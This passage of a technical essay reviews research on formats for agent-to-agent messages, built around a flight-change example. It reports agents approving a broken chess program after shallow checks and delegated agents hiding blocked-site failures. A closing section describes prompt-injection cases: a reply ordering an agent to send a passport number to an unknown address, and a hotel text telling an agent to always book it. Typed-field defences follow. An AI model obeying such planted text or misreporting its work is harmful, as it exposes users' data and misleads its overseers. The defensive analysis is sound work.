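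The flight-change request is short and has little repetition to remove, and the instructions that teach a model TOON may take more tokens than the notation saves. TOON is better suited to a list of 31 quotes. The airline's software could convert the list before the model reads it, and the model could reply in JSON.

### Filling in the flight form

Most of these experiments gave one model a puzzle and checked its answer, rather than having one agent send a message to another. A flight request is also easier than competition maths, because the traveller's agent mainly copies a booking code, a date and a price limit into fields. The function-call test is the closest match, and it showed no loss of performance from requiring a format. But models did better with prose in the Natural Language Tools experiments, where they chose tools by answering YES or NO, so this result may not hold for every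 model and prompt.

The airline's agent has the harder job if it must apply fare rules before filling in `charged_usd_cents`. It should work out the charge first and then write the JSON. A model with thinking can do this in one call. Without thinking, a second call to convert the answer roughly doubles the number of tokens. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses fewer tokens. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software enforces the format from there. In their later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

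Putting a reasoning field before the answer in the message would also help the model, but the other company would then receive the reasoning. If a traveller's agent wrote "the limit is $120, though the traveller would probably pay $150", the other company would learn that it could probably charge more. An agent dealing with another company should therefore reason in a private step before writing the message.

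If an agent sends its message in prose, the receiver has to do the formatting instead. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), four models solved 77% to 85% of the school maths problems, but none of their replies were valid JSON. The models hadn't been asked for JSON, but a payment system couldn't have used any of their answers.

Enforcement makes errors harder to detect. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that in small models a strict schema turned many invalid replies into valid ones with wrong answers. Those replies pass validation, so the software doesn't retry them. A developer who turns enforcement on should therefore compare the share of correct charges before and after, because the share of valid replies will improve even if accuracy doesn't.

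The airline also can't choose the model that fills in its request form. Some travellers' agents will run on strong models and others on cheap ones, and Haiku's results suggest that a cheap model can reach its reply limit on a long form before it gets to the fields that matter. The airline needs all seven fields in the flight schema. If it also required a summary of the trip, a list of assumptions and a check of each assumption, it would have more text to read and would probably receive more wrong dates.

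## Does structure keep information intact from one agent to the next?

Several agents may rewrite a flight request before it reaches the one that searches for seats. The traveller tells a personal assistant, which briefs a travel agency's agent, which briefs the airline's agent, which briefs a fourth agent to do the search. Each has to restate a message it did not write, usually without access to the original. If the travel agency's agent leaves out the ninety minutes the traveller needs between flights, the airline's agent can't tell that anything is missing. In most of the single-answer tests in the last section, by contrast, the model had access to the whole question while it wrote.

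Small losses also multiply. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a chain that passes along a yes-or-no verdict. The verdict starts with a bias μ₀, a measure of how much better it is than a coin toss, and each handoff preserves a fraction γ of that bias. After L handoffs the bias is

μ_L = γ^L · μ₀

Six handoffs preserve 94% of the bias if γ is 0.99, 74% if it is 0.95, and 26% if it is 0.8. A format that brought γ slightly closer to 1 would therefore make a big difference in a long chain.

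### Twelve facts and six handoffs

Zeng (2026) measured this loss for five formats in *Faithful, Not Corrective*. Each test began with a short brief containing twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a delivery, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain and which actions are forbidden. The first agent rewrote the brief in a given format. Five more agents then rewrote it in turn, each seeing only the previous message and instructed to pass on everything.

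The formats were free prose, precise prose, JSON, triples and key-value lines. Agents writing precise prose were also told to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. The JSON had six fixed fields, including people, quantities and prohibitions. Each triple was a line with a subject, relation and object, such as "booking | departs on | 4 May". For key-value lines, the agents made up a field name for each fact. After every handoff, a strong model read only the latest message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared the answers with the facts in the brief.

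When every agent was DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, all five formats kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six handoffs. Precise prose kept 100% with 143 tokens per message, 26% fewer than JSON, which kept 99.8% with 194. The saving rises to about 63% for a customer who also pays for the model's hidden reasoning, because the model reasoned about four times as much before writing JSON. Key-value lines were the shortest format, at 135 tokens, but lost 2.7% of the facts, nearly all at the first handoff.

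Real agents have other work to do while they pass messages on, so Zeng ran a version in which each agent first had to explain which item was most urgent. The messages grew by between 24% and 53%, but the share of facts preserved changed by less than two percentage points in every format.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Zeng then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Now the format mattered.

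| Format | Facts correct after first handoff | After sixth handoff | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 96.2% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 62.3% | 14.2 |
| Triples | 81.9% | 61.2% | 20.7 |

Free prose lost 21.8 points between the first and sixth handoffs and finished third, behind JSON.

The first effect is information loss when a model converts prose into a format. The small model had to sort twelve facts into JSON fields and misstated or omitted a fifth of them. Only 1% of its JSON messages were invalid, so a syntax check would have passed nearly all of them. The second effect is drift, the gradual loss as agents repeatedly rewrite the message. JSON drifted far less than the other formats. Of the facts that were correct after the first handoff, 94% were still correct after the sixth with JSON, compared with 74% to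 85% with the others.

Structure alone doesn't explain JSON's low drift, because triples drifted almost as much as free prose. Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first handoff, but then drifted three times as fast. Zeng attributes this difference to JSON's six fixed fields, which give every fact a place that each agent recognises and fills in again, whereas key-value lines have no fixed list of names. That is plausible, but models have also seen a lot of JSON in training, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

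A format with a high initial cost and little drift should eventually beat one with the opposite profile. If e is the share of facts that survive the first handoff and r the fraction that each later handoff preserves, the share left after n handoffs is e · rⁿ⁻¹. From the table, r is about 0.988 for JSON and 0.968 for precise prose. The two formats are level when

n − 1 = ln(0.962 / 0.800) / ln(0.988 / 0.968) ≈ 9

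which is at the tenth handoff. Zeng also puts the crossover at nine or ten, but the experiment stopped at six, and few requests pass through ten small models. The lead of precise prose at the sixth handoff is itself uncertain. It was 6.3 points on the question test, a difference that could be chance, and 1.5 points when Zeng counted facts whose exact wording survived.

The experiment compares only two models, which differ in maker and design as well as size. A partial repeat with a second strong model gave much the same pattern as with the first strong model. The format stops mattering at some unknown point between a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a current strong model.

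### A wrong name in the message

Low drift would be less desirable if a message already contained a mistake. To test this with the small model, Zeng took the message after the third handoff and replaced one person's name with a name that was not in the brief. Zeng then continued the chain from both versions, with and without the false name.

After the sixth handoff, the false name remained in 100% of chains using precise prose, 97% of those using JSON, and 83% of those using key-value lines, the lowest of any format. But key-value lines also lost true names more often than most formats. In the untouched copies, the true name survived in 86% to 100% of chains, so the agents passed on true and false names about equally well.

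The mistake did not visibly spread to the other eleven facts in any format. But the samples were small (28 to 37 chains per format), and Zeng can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points for free prose.

No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief implied what it should be. A contract can include that kind of clue deliberately. For example, a flight request could contain both the date, 2027-05-04, and the weekday, Tuesday. If an agent changes the date to 2027-04-05, which is a Monday, ordinary software can detect the conflict and return the message. The software can't determine which value is right, and it won't detect an error if an agent changes both so that they still match. Zeng did not test this kind of redundancy, so nobody knows how often agents would introduce or fix such conflicts.

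### When the receiver trusts a wrong message

An agent that receives a wrong value may have better evidence of its own. The airline's agent, for example, might receive a message from another agent that puts the charge at $115 when its own fare rules put it at $129. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the better evidence in such cases.

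Gong and colleagues tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks, one on writing database queries and four on answering questions from texts. The receiver always had enough evidence to solve the task. The researchers first identified the tasks that each receiver could solve without help, then showed it another model's answer and ran it again. Of the 2,667 cases that the receivers could solve alone, seeing the other model's answer turned 297 (11.1%) from right to wrong. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task set. In 77 of the 82 changes that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the same wrong answer the other model gave.

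Several remedies failed. The receivers followed wrong answers about as often when the message was labeled "unverified tool output" as when it carried a colleague's name, which suggests that a typed field for the source's status would do little by itself. Telling the receivers to prioritize the evidence did not help, nor did having them answer before they saw the message. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the written reasoning that Gong and colleagues examined, receivers often cited the right evidence and then gave the wrong answer.

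Deleting the wrong messages recovered some of the loss. On tasks where the first model had been wrong, deletion raised accuracy by 10.9 points on database queries, and by 6.7 and 1.7 points on two of the question sets. Giving the task to a different receiver as well added another 10.9 to 24.1 points. But Gong and colleagues already knew which messages were wrong. A real filter would also delete some correct ones, at a cost of 20.7 to 25.4 points on those tasks. If deleting a wrong message gains g points and deleting a correct one costs c, a filter pays only when the share of its deletions that are justified exceeds

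c / (g + c)

This threshold is about 66% for the database queries and 94% for the question set with the smallest gain, where only 16 messages were wrong. A filter that was right 80% of the time would therefore help with the database queries but do harm on that question set.

A message with a wrong answer can still help the receiver. On one question set, wrong messages from the model Kimi K2.6 improved the receiver's answer in 22 cases, mostly on questions the receiver could not answer alone. In 86% of those cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, although its final answer was different. A typed reply with a single answer field would have left out that reasoning and passed on only the wrong answer.

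Gong and colleagues did not compare message formats, so their results don't show whether a receiver would trust a wrong number in a JSON field more or less than the same number in a sentence.

### Formats in teams of agents

Zeng's agents only had to repeat a brief, whereas Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared formats in teams that solved problems together. The teams answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and wrote programs for coding contests. Their messages were free-form prose, semi-structured text with labels such as status, evidence and confidence, or JSON with fixed fields for the same things.

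Bai and Shi measured each format with the original system prompts (the agents' standing instructions) and again after a program had tuned those prompts. One tuning method, GEPA, has a larger model read failed attempts and rewrite the instructions. The other, MIPRO, tries combinations of new instructions and worked examples.

| Message format | Before tuning | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
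| Free-form | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Semi-structured | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Structured | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

The scores are average percentages of problems solved. Before tuning, free-form messages led structured JSON messages by 3.2 points. GEPA reduced this lead to less than a point, and after MIPRO the structured messages were 2.9 points ahead. A developer choosing a format from these scores would therefore have made a different choice after MIPRO than before tuning.

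Neither lead is very secure. Bai and Shi used a single model with nine billion parameters and thinking turned off. The scores move in steps that imply only about 100 Wikipedia questions and 50 coding problems. The structured lead after MIPRO also depends heavily on the arrangement in which all the agents exchange messages, where the score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 28% to 48%. Leaving that case out for every format reduces the lead from 2.9 points to 1.1.

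Part of the original gap appeared even without handoffs. In one of the four arrangements, the agents worked separately and software counted their votes, so no agent read another's message. Free-form output still scored six points higher than structured output on the Wikipedia questions and four points higher on the coding problems. These two cases account for almost 40% of the overall gap before tuning, likely because structured formats also lower scores in single answers.

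### Chains that transform the content

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports a far worse result than any of Zeng's. The test used GPT-4.1 mini on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single agent got 90.7% right. Chains of two and three agents got 41.2% and 43.5%, and a chain of five got 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

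The task behind these figures was very different from passing on a brief. The first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it. Later agents saw only the previous agent's message, not the question or the options. If the analysis didn't repeat the options, a later agent had to choose a letter without knowing what the letters stood for. Most of the loss, 49.5 points, came at the first handoff. The result is a good warning against dividing a question this way, but it is poor evidence that accuracy must collapse over five handoffs. When instructed to repeat everything, Zeng's strong model had lost almost nothing after six handoffs.

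Ao and colleagues also tried a structured message, in which the first agent gave a probability for each of the four options. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain scored 75.2% with these messages and 58.1% with prose. This gap is weak evidence about format, because an agent that assigns probabilities has effectively answered the question, and the agent writing prose was not allowed to answer it. A fair test would have let both agents pass an answer to the next agent.

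Their mathematics is more general than the experiment. Let Y be the correct answer, M₀ the original information and M_ℓ the message after ℓ handoffs. If every agent works only from the previous message, and the loss is the usual logarithmic penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct answer, the least loss achievable after L handoffs exceeds the least achievable from the original by

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

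Each term measures how much information about the answer is lost from one message to the next. No term can be negative, so rewriting a message in any format can't restore what an earlier agent dropped, and an agent can recover it only from another source. In a separate test, Ao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini questions about 200 fictional entities. It answered 24.3% correctly from memory and 82.7% when it could look the entities up.

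Many handoffs require agents to transform content because the full record is too long to pass on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight rounds had reached about the level the single agent reached after four.

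Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Each writer had seen only one round and the previous note, so a rule that becomes clear only after several rounds never made it into the notes. When Liu let the writer consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. The length limit was not the main problem, since the games' designers could state all the rules in 300 characters. The change of agent was not the main problem either, since a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single player.

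Telling the writers to keep a structured ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open changed little. The ledger gave them a place to record a rule they had not yet worked out.

### Facts that lose their restrictions

Short summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. Suppose the traveller tells the assistant that the flight must be on 4 May because of a hospital appointment, and asks it not to tell the airline why. A summary for the travel agency might keep the appointment but drop the request for secrecy. The agency's agent would then have no reason to withhold the appointment from the airline.

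*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 36 invented office scenarios. On a scale where 1 means that every restriction survived word for word, free-text summaries scored about 0.80 with no length limit and about 0.57 with a limit of 25 words. The 25-word summaries still kept nearly all the facts needed for the task. People may not notice such losses. According to *Lost Before Translation* (2026), repeated rewriting by AI filters content in ways that human readers can miss or even prefer.

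The wording of a restriction strongly affected whether the next agent kept a fact private. When that agent received a vague phrase such as "use discretion", the three models that Wang and colleagues tested revealed the fact in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. An explicit prohibition reduced this to under 15%. With a typed field listing who may see each fact, there were no leaks in 48 trials on either of the two main models. But the researchers had filled in that field themselves from the correct answers. When they deliberately entered the wrong audience, the fact leaked in 44 of 48 trials, as often as with no restriction. An agent that has to fill in the field from a conversation will sometimes enter the wrong audience too.

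### Copying the fields without a model

In Zeng's test, a model rewrote the whole JSON object at every handoff, but a typed interface doesn't require that. The traveller's assistant can fill in the booking code, the date and the price limit once, and ordinary software can copy those fields into each later message while the models write only the parts that change. The date then can't change along the way, however small the models are. Zeng suggests, but did not test, a similar division in which a strong model fills in the schema and weaker ones pass it on.

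Prose can't offer the same guarantee unless the software forwards it word for word, which is often sensible. The airline's agent could send the seat-search agent the original request along with its own instructions, so that the need for ninety minutes between flights is still passed on if those instructions omit it. Forwarding the original between companies is riskier because it may contain the hospital appointment. The assistant should then send the airline only the fields it needs and keep the full conversation to itself.

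Validation can also catch a dropped field, such as a minimum connection time, if the schema requires it. Strong models with precise instructions rarely left anything out in Zeng's test, so this check helps most when the chain includes a small model.

Copying can't correct a date the assistant misheard, so the assistant should read the date back to the traveller before sending the first message.

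## Does a valid message mean the agents understand each other?

The flight change can go wrong even if every message passes validation and every field arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. The traveller's agent may have misheard the month and written `2027-04-04` instead of `2027-05-04`. The airline's agent may leave out taxes when it compares the cost with the $120 limit, arrive at $115, and charge $129. A travel agency's agent that handles forty bookings a day may copy another customer's code, so the airline moves that customer's flight and returns a valid itinerary for the wrong person.

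| Fault | What a better schema can do | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong month | Require the weekday as well as the date | Reading the date back to the traveller |
| Limit read without taxes | Define the limit in the field's description | A question before payment, or comparing the charge with the limit |
| Wrong passenger | Require a surname in the request and the reply | Comparing the name on the itinerary with the traveller's |

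A better schema helps mostly by giving software something to compare. The reply schema for the flight change lists flights and times but no passenger, so the traveller's software could not detect a stranger's itinerary. If both messages included a surname, either company could catch the mix-up with a line of code, unless the agent had also copied the surname from the wrong record. The weekday protects less, because an agent that believes the traveller said April will write the correct weekday for 4 April.

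### What protocols do about meaning

Most agent protocols leave it to the developer to make sure that agents understand each other. Yuan and colleagues, who surveyed 18 protocols in April 2026, divide communication into three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, and the syntactic layer fixes their form through schemas, task states and error codes. At the semantic layer, agents establish that they mean the same thing. For this layer, the researchers checked the protocols for ways to ask for clarification, keep a shared context and verify results.

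Thirteen of the 18 protocols get full marks for transport. Support for meaning is much rarer, and Yuan and colleagues single out A2A, Agora and the lesser-known PXP as the exceptions. MCP gets no marks for meaning. Its schemas can fix the arguments of a tool called `book_flight`, but they can't establish that both sides mean the same thing by booking a flight. One might expect the call to hold a seat and the other to pay for it.

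The scores are judgements based on specifications, not tests of agents at work. MCP's score for clarification looks harsh, because its servers could already send users a form with a question. A good score doesn't guarantee that agents will seek clarification, since an agent using A2A can still guess instead of requesting more input.

Yuan and colleagues propose that each operation state what must be true before and after it, and that data carry units, time zones and identities. For the flight change, the booking must belong to the named traveller beforehand, and afterwards the same person must hold a seat on the requested date at a charge within the limit. Ordinary software can check all of this. If a protocol has no place for such checks, each developer has to build them into prompts and wrappers, and agents from other companies can't count on them.

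### "This might need escalation"

When agents communicate in prose, it can be hard for one to tell whether the other has even stopped working. Suppose the airline's agent finds a seat for $129 and writes, "This might need escalation." It may be waiting for someone to approve the extra $9, or it may have already booked the seat and be making a suggestion.

*From Black Box to Data Contract* (Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich, 2025) gives three examples of agent reports that all mention escalation but mean different things. An agent that writes "I think this might need escalation" is blocked, one that writes "I'd suggest considering escalation" is proposing an optional next step, and one that writes "I've completed this, should I escalate?" has finished. Some systems use a second model to work out which is meant, but that model can also misread the report.

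The proposed format, UpFormat, puts the status in a typed field with six possible values: `submitted`, `waiting`, `completed`, `failed`, `needsHumanDecision` and `followup`. A separate text field holds the explanation. The value `needsHumanDecision` means that the agent can't continue without an answer, while `followup` means that it asks for an answer but has a default. In a hiring example, a person can choose which candidates to invite, and the software invites the top two if no reply comes.

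The model outputs whether it can proceed and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and ordinary code converts these into one of the six status values. In the example, any confidence below 0.5 produces `needsHumanDecision`, even if the model outputs that it can proceed.

Rajagopal and colleagues argue that this makes the handling of uncertain cases consistent, but in their own example the same prompt might produce a confidence of 0.45 in one run and 0.52 in the next, on opposite sides of the threshold. For the flight change, it would be safer to set the status from a fact, such as a charge above the limit. They left testing to future work, so the case for UpFormat rests on the clarity of its signals rather than on a measured drop in failures.

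### How often agents misunderstand each other

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe how six experts examined 150 records of agents at work and developed a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks.

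Six of the modes make up a category called inter-agent misalignment, which accounts for about 32% of the failures. This figure overstates how often agents misunderstood each other, because the largest mode in the category, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which can happen without a second agent. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8%.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) recounted the same data and found misalignment in 53.3% of the records. This is compatible with the 32% because one record can contain several failures. The other two categories, faults in the system's design and in checking the work, also each appeared in more than half of the records.

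Neither figure applies to agent systems in general. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures reported in developers' GitHub discussions and found that 63% were of types not covered by MAST. When *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, the most common errors were checking work incorrectly and ignoring the other agent's input, which the agent may still have understood.

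Mistakes also matter less if the agents correct them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 agent debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a correct one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that gap follows by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected it. Agents also kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, which is a more informative difference.

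### How a book became a song

A wrong framing can easily pass from one agent to another during delegation, because the receiver sees only the sender's version of the task. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with a pair in which one agent delegated each search to another. Both agents in a pair used the same model. Some questions were about facts from before the models' training ended, and others were about newer facts.

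The single agent and the pair both averaged 77% on the older facts, but on the newer ones the single agent scored 75% and the pair 66%. The effect varied across the four models, and the smallest, Qwen3-30B, usually did better with delegation.

Some of the errors came from details the delegating agent had added. One request was for the release years of several titles, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 didn't recognise the novel and asked the second agent about a song of the same name by Lord Huron. The second agent correctly replied that the song came out in 2015, so the answer to the original request was wrong. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a new title was, it was right only 6% of the time.

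A typed field for the kind of work would have prevented this only if whoever filled it in knew the correct value. GPT-5 would have entered "song", which is valid but wrong. The single agent could make the same wrong guess, but it saw the search results and could correct it. The second agent in a pair sometimes saw contrary evidence too, but still followed its instructions. Asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, it came across the 2026 novel of that name three times and still answered 1913.

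Failures also went unreported. When a website refused access, the single agent still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for the pair. The delegating agent received only the final answer, with no notice that the site was blocked, so it might repeat the request. Stojanovska and colleagues told the second agent to report such failures, but the gains were limited.

### How often agents ask

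The delegating agent could have asked whether the title was a book. Experiments with incomplete requests suggest that agents often guess instead, especially about limits.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed parts of each request or made them ambiguous. The affected part could be the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a constraint on what the agent was allowed to do. Five models ran the tasks in four harnesses (software that gives a model tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

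| Problem with the request | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

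A $120 limit that doesn't mention taxes is an ambiguous constraint, and agents asked a question in only 5.8% of runs with this kind of gap. An agent can finish the job without noticing that a limit is unclear, whereas it can't get far without a goal.

Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks in the last row, but the success rate is 0% because Huang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it also obeyed restrictions that the request no longer contained. The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. It assumes that an answer would have supplied everything missing, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

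Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the full request and answered. On 100 tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts, and its share rose from 47% to 78%. The gains would be smaller in ordinary work, because half of the tasks were chosen as ones that agents couldn't do without the missing detail. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks than before.

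The same model can ask questions far more often in one experiment than in another. On office tasks from one benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from the same benchmark and reports 52%, 23% and 0%, respectively. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did ask, they first did so about halfway through the work on average. An agent changing a flight could already have given up the old seat by then.

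Training can help agents judge when to ask. Using the method in *CLEAT* (2026), agents asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant material.

### Making a gap visible

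Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could do more harm than deleting it. Agents given the vague phrase often guessed wrong with confidence, whereas a deletion could make them notice that something was missing.

A typed interface can expose missing information so that an agent asks for it instead of guessing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot to arrange a conference trip. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, which assumes that the employee is an executive leaving from head office. If the request instead has empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent stops and asks. This example is illustrative rather than experimental, but the mechanism is sound because ordinary software can detect an empty field and block the booking.

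It works only if the schema lets the sender leave a field empty, since a chatbot that must supply an airport may invent one. It also can't reveal a need the schema has no field for, such as the ninety minutes between flights.

### Ways to agree, and what they cost

Worked examples settle what a term means before any request arrives. The airline could publish one in which the limit is $120, the fare difference $95, the fee $20 and the taxes $14, and the correct reply is `fare_above_limit`. An agent that reads it carefully should understand that the limit includes taxes. Somebody has to write the example and keep it current, and the model has to read it with every request, which uses tokens. The example also doesn't cover vouchers or five o'clock departures.

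Restating the task, as in NLIP's read-back, can catch more errors, but it adds another exchange. For example, the airline's agent could write before acting that it will move the named passenger to Tuesday 4 May 2027 for at most $120, taxes included. If the traveller's own agent had misheard the month, the restatement would not reveal the mistake unless the traveller read it too.

A question costs less of everyone's time than a full restatement, provided the agent knows what to ask. Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

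p · L > c

If the airline's agent would guess wrongly about taxes one time in five, and the mistake costs the traveller $14, the expected loss is $2.80. Asking a question that the traveller's agent can answer costs about two cents, based on the prose exchange in the Agora weather example, so the airline's agent should ask. If the question has to interrupt the traveller in a meeting, guessing may look better, though a company that charges people without permission will lose more than $14. An agent can make this comparison only if it realises it is guessing.

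Pu and colleagues found that their description of the user affected how often Sonnet 4.5 interrupted with questions and how much progress it made. When told that the user was a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. When told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124.

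In most of these experiments, an agent asks questions of a person or a program simulating one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, tested questions between agents. They first classified errors from 824 logs by what went wrong at the handoff. Wrong intermediate results made up 36.8% of the errors, missing details 29.1%, and names or references that the agents understood differently 27.3%. The rest came from giving tasks to agents that couldn't do them. They then trained a small model to read each message between agents and ask one of them a short question when necessary.

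Having a small model ask the questions raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 points across four existing agent systems, and using GPT-5 raised them by 4.4 to 4.7. In one system's maths test, the small model added 8% to the time and 4.9% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% to the time and 34% to the cost. A single question resolved 82.5% of the missing details but only 58.3% of the confused references, perhaps because neither agent detects that it has misunderstood a name. The tests were maths problems, general-knowledge questions and short programs, which involve far fewer unstated preferences than a traveller's request does. The main comparison also didn't include a version in which the extra model reviewed the messages without asking questions, so some of the gain may come from the review.

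Acceptance tests check the result instead of the conversation. Cemri and colleagues describe agents that wrote a chess program and approved it after shallow checks, although it didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the original goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6 points. For the flight change, the traveller's software can compare the passenger, the date and the charge with what the traveller asked for. This would catch the airline's misreading of the limit even if nobody had thought to ask about taxes.

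The tests need to come from the traveller's own words. If the software takes the expected date from the agent's request, an April booking will match an April request and pass, even if the traveller asked for a different month. The tests also need to run before payment, because after that a failed test can only lead to a dispute over a refund. The airline would have to hold the seat and return the proposed itinerary first, which adds a step and ties up a seat that somebody else might buy. Some requests can't be turned into tests. Software can confirm that a connection lasts ninety minutes, but if the traveller asked for "an easy connection", somebody has to ask what that means.

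## Can a typed interface stop data from acting as instructions?

Suppose the airline's reply contains the new itinerary and, below it, a sentence ordering the traveller's agent to send the passport number to an unfamiliar address. The traveller's agent asked for data, but the model that reads the reply also takes its orders in prose. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the model's output as

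F(p ‖ d)

where p is the instruction, d is the data, and ‖ joins the two texts end to end. The model receives a single text and has to work out which parts are orders. A prompt injection succeeds when it gets this wrong.

A malicious instruction can reach the traveller's agent through an airline that isn't hostile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant that reads hotel descriptions, one of which might contain an instruction to always book that hotel. If the airline's agent copies a partner hotel's text into its reply, it passes on any such instruction in that text. Withholding tools, as Sikaroudi's library does, limits the damage, but the model can still misuse any tool it has at that moment.

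### A fare and a note

An instruction can't fit into `lowest_extra_usd_cents` because the validator accepts only a whole number there. If the reply also had a free-text `notes` field, the sentence about the passport would pass validation. A typed interface therefore gives protection only in fields whose types can't hold sentences.

By that standard, the reply schema for the flight change has a hole. Its `flight` field accepts any text, although it needs to hold only a flight number. A pattern closes the gap:

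```json
"flight": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{2}[0-9]{1,4}$" }
```

The departure and arrival times could also contain sentences if the validator ignores the date format. In the request, `request_id` must have at least 16 characters but has no maximum length. The airline can keep that value away from its model, because only ordinary software needs it.

This suggests that a model with tools should read only numbers, yes-or-no values, checked dates and codes, and choices from a list that its own side has approved. Free text should go to a person or to a model without tools. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists, because a long series of permitted values could spell out a message.

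They tested this approach on three agents. In each, one model read the untrusted text and filled in the permitted fields, and another model chose the actions.

| Agent | What the acting model received | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
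| Scheduling | A list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Bug type, file numbers, line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design. The performance loss depends on how much of the useful content fits into the fields. A time slot holds nearly everything a scheduler needs, but a bug report often explains the fault in sentences. Without those sentences, the typed agent fixed about a third fewer bugs.

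Most replies about a flight change fit into typed fields, as time slots do. But the airline's agent may also advise passengers to allow an extra hour on 4 May because of building work. If the schema has no field for this advice, the traveller's agent never receives it. A designer can put the advice in a note that only the traveller reads, but then the agent can't act on it, for instance by moving the taxi booking to an earlier time.

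### CaMeL: planning before reading

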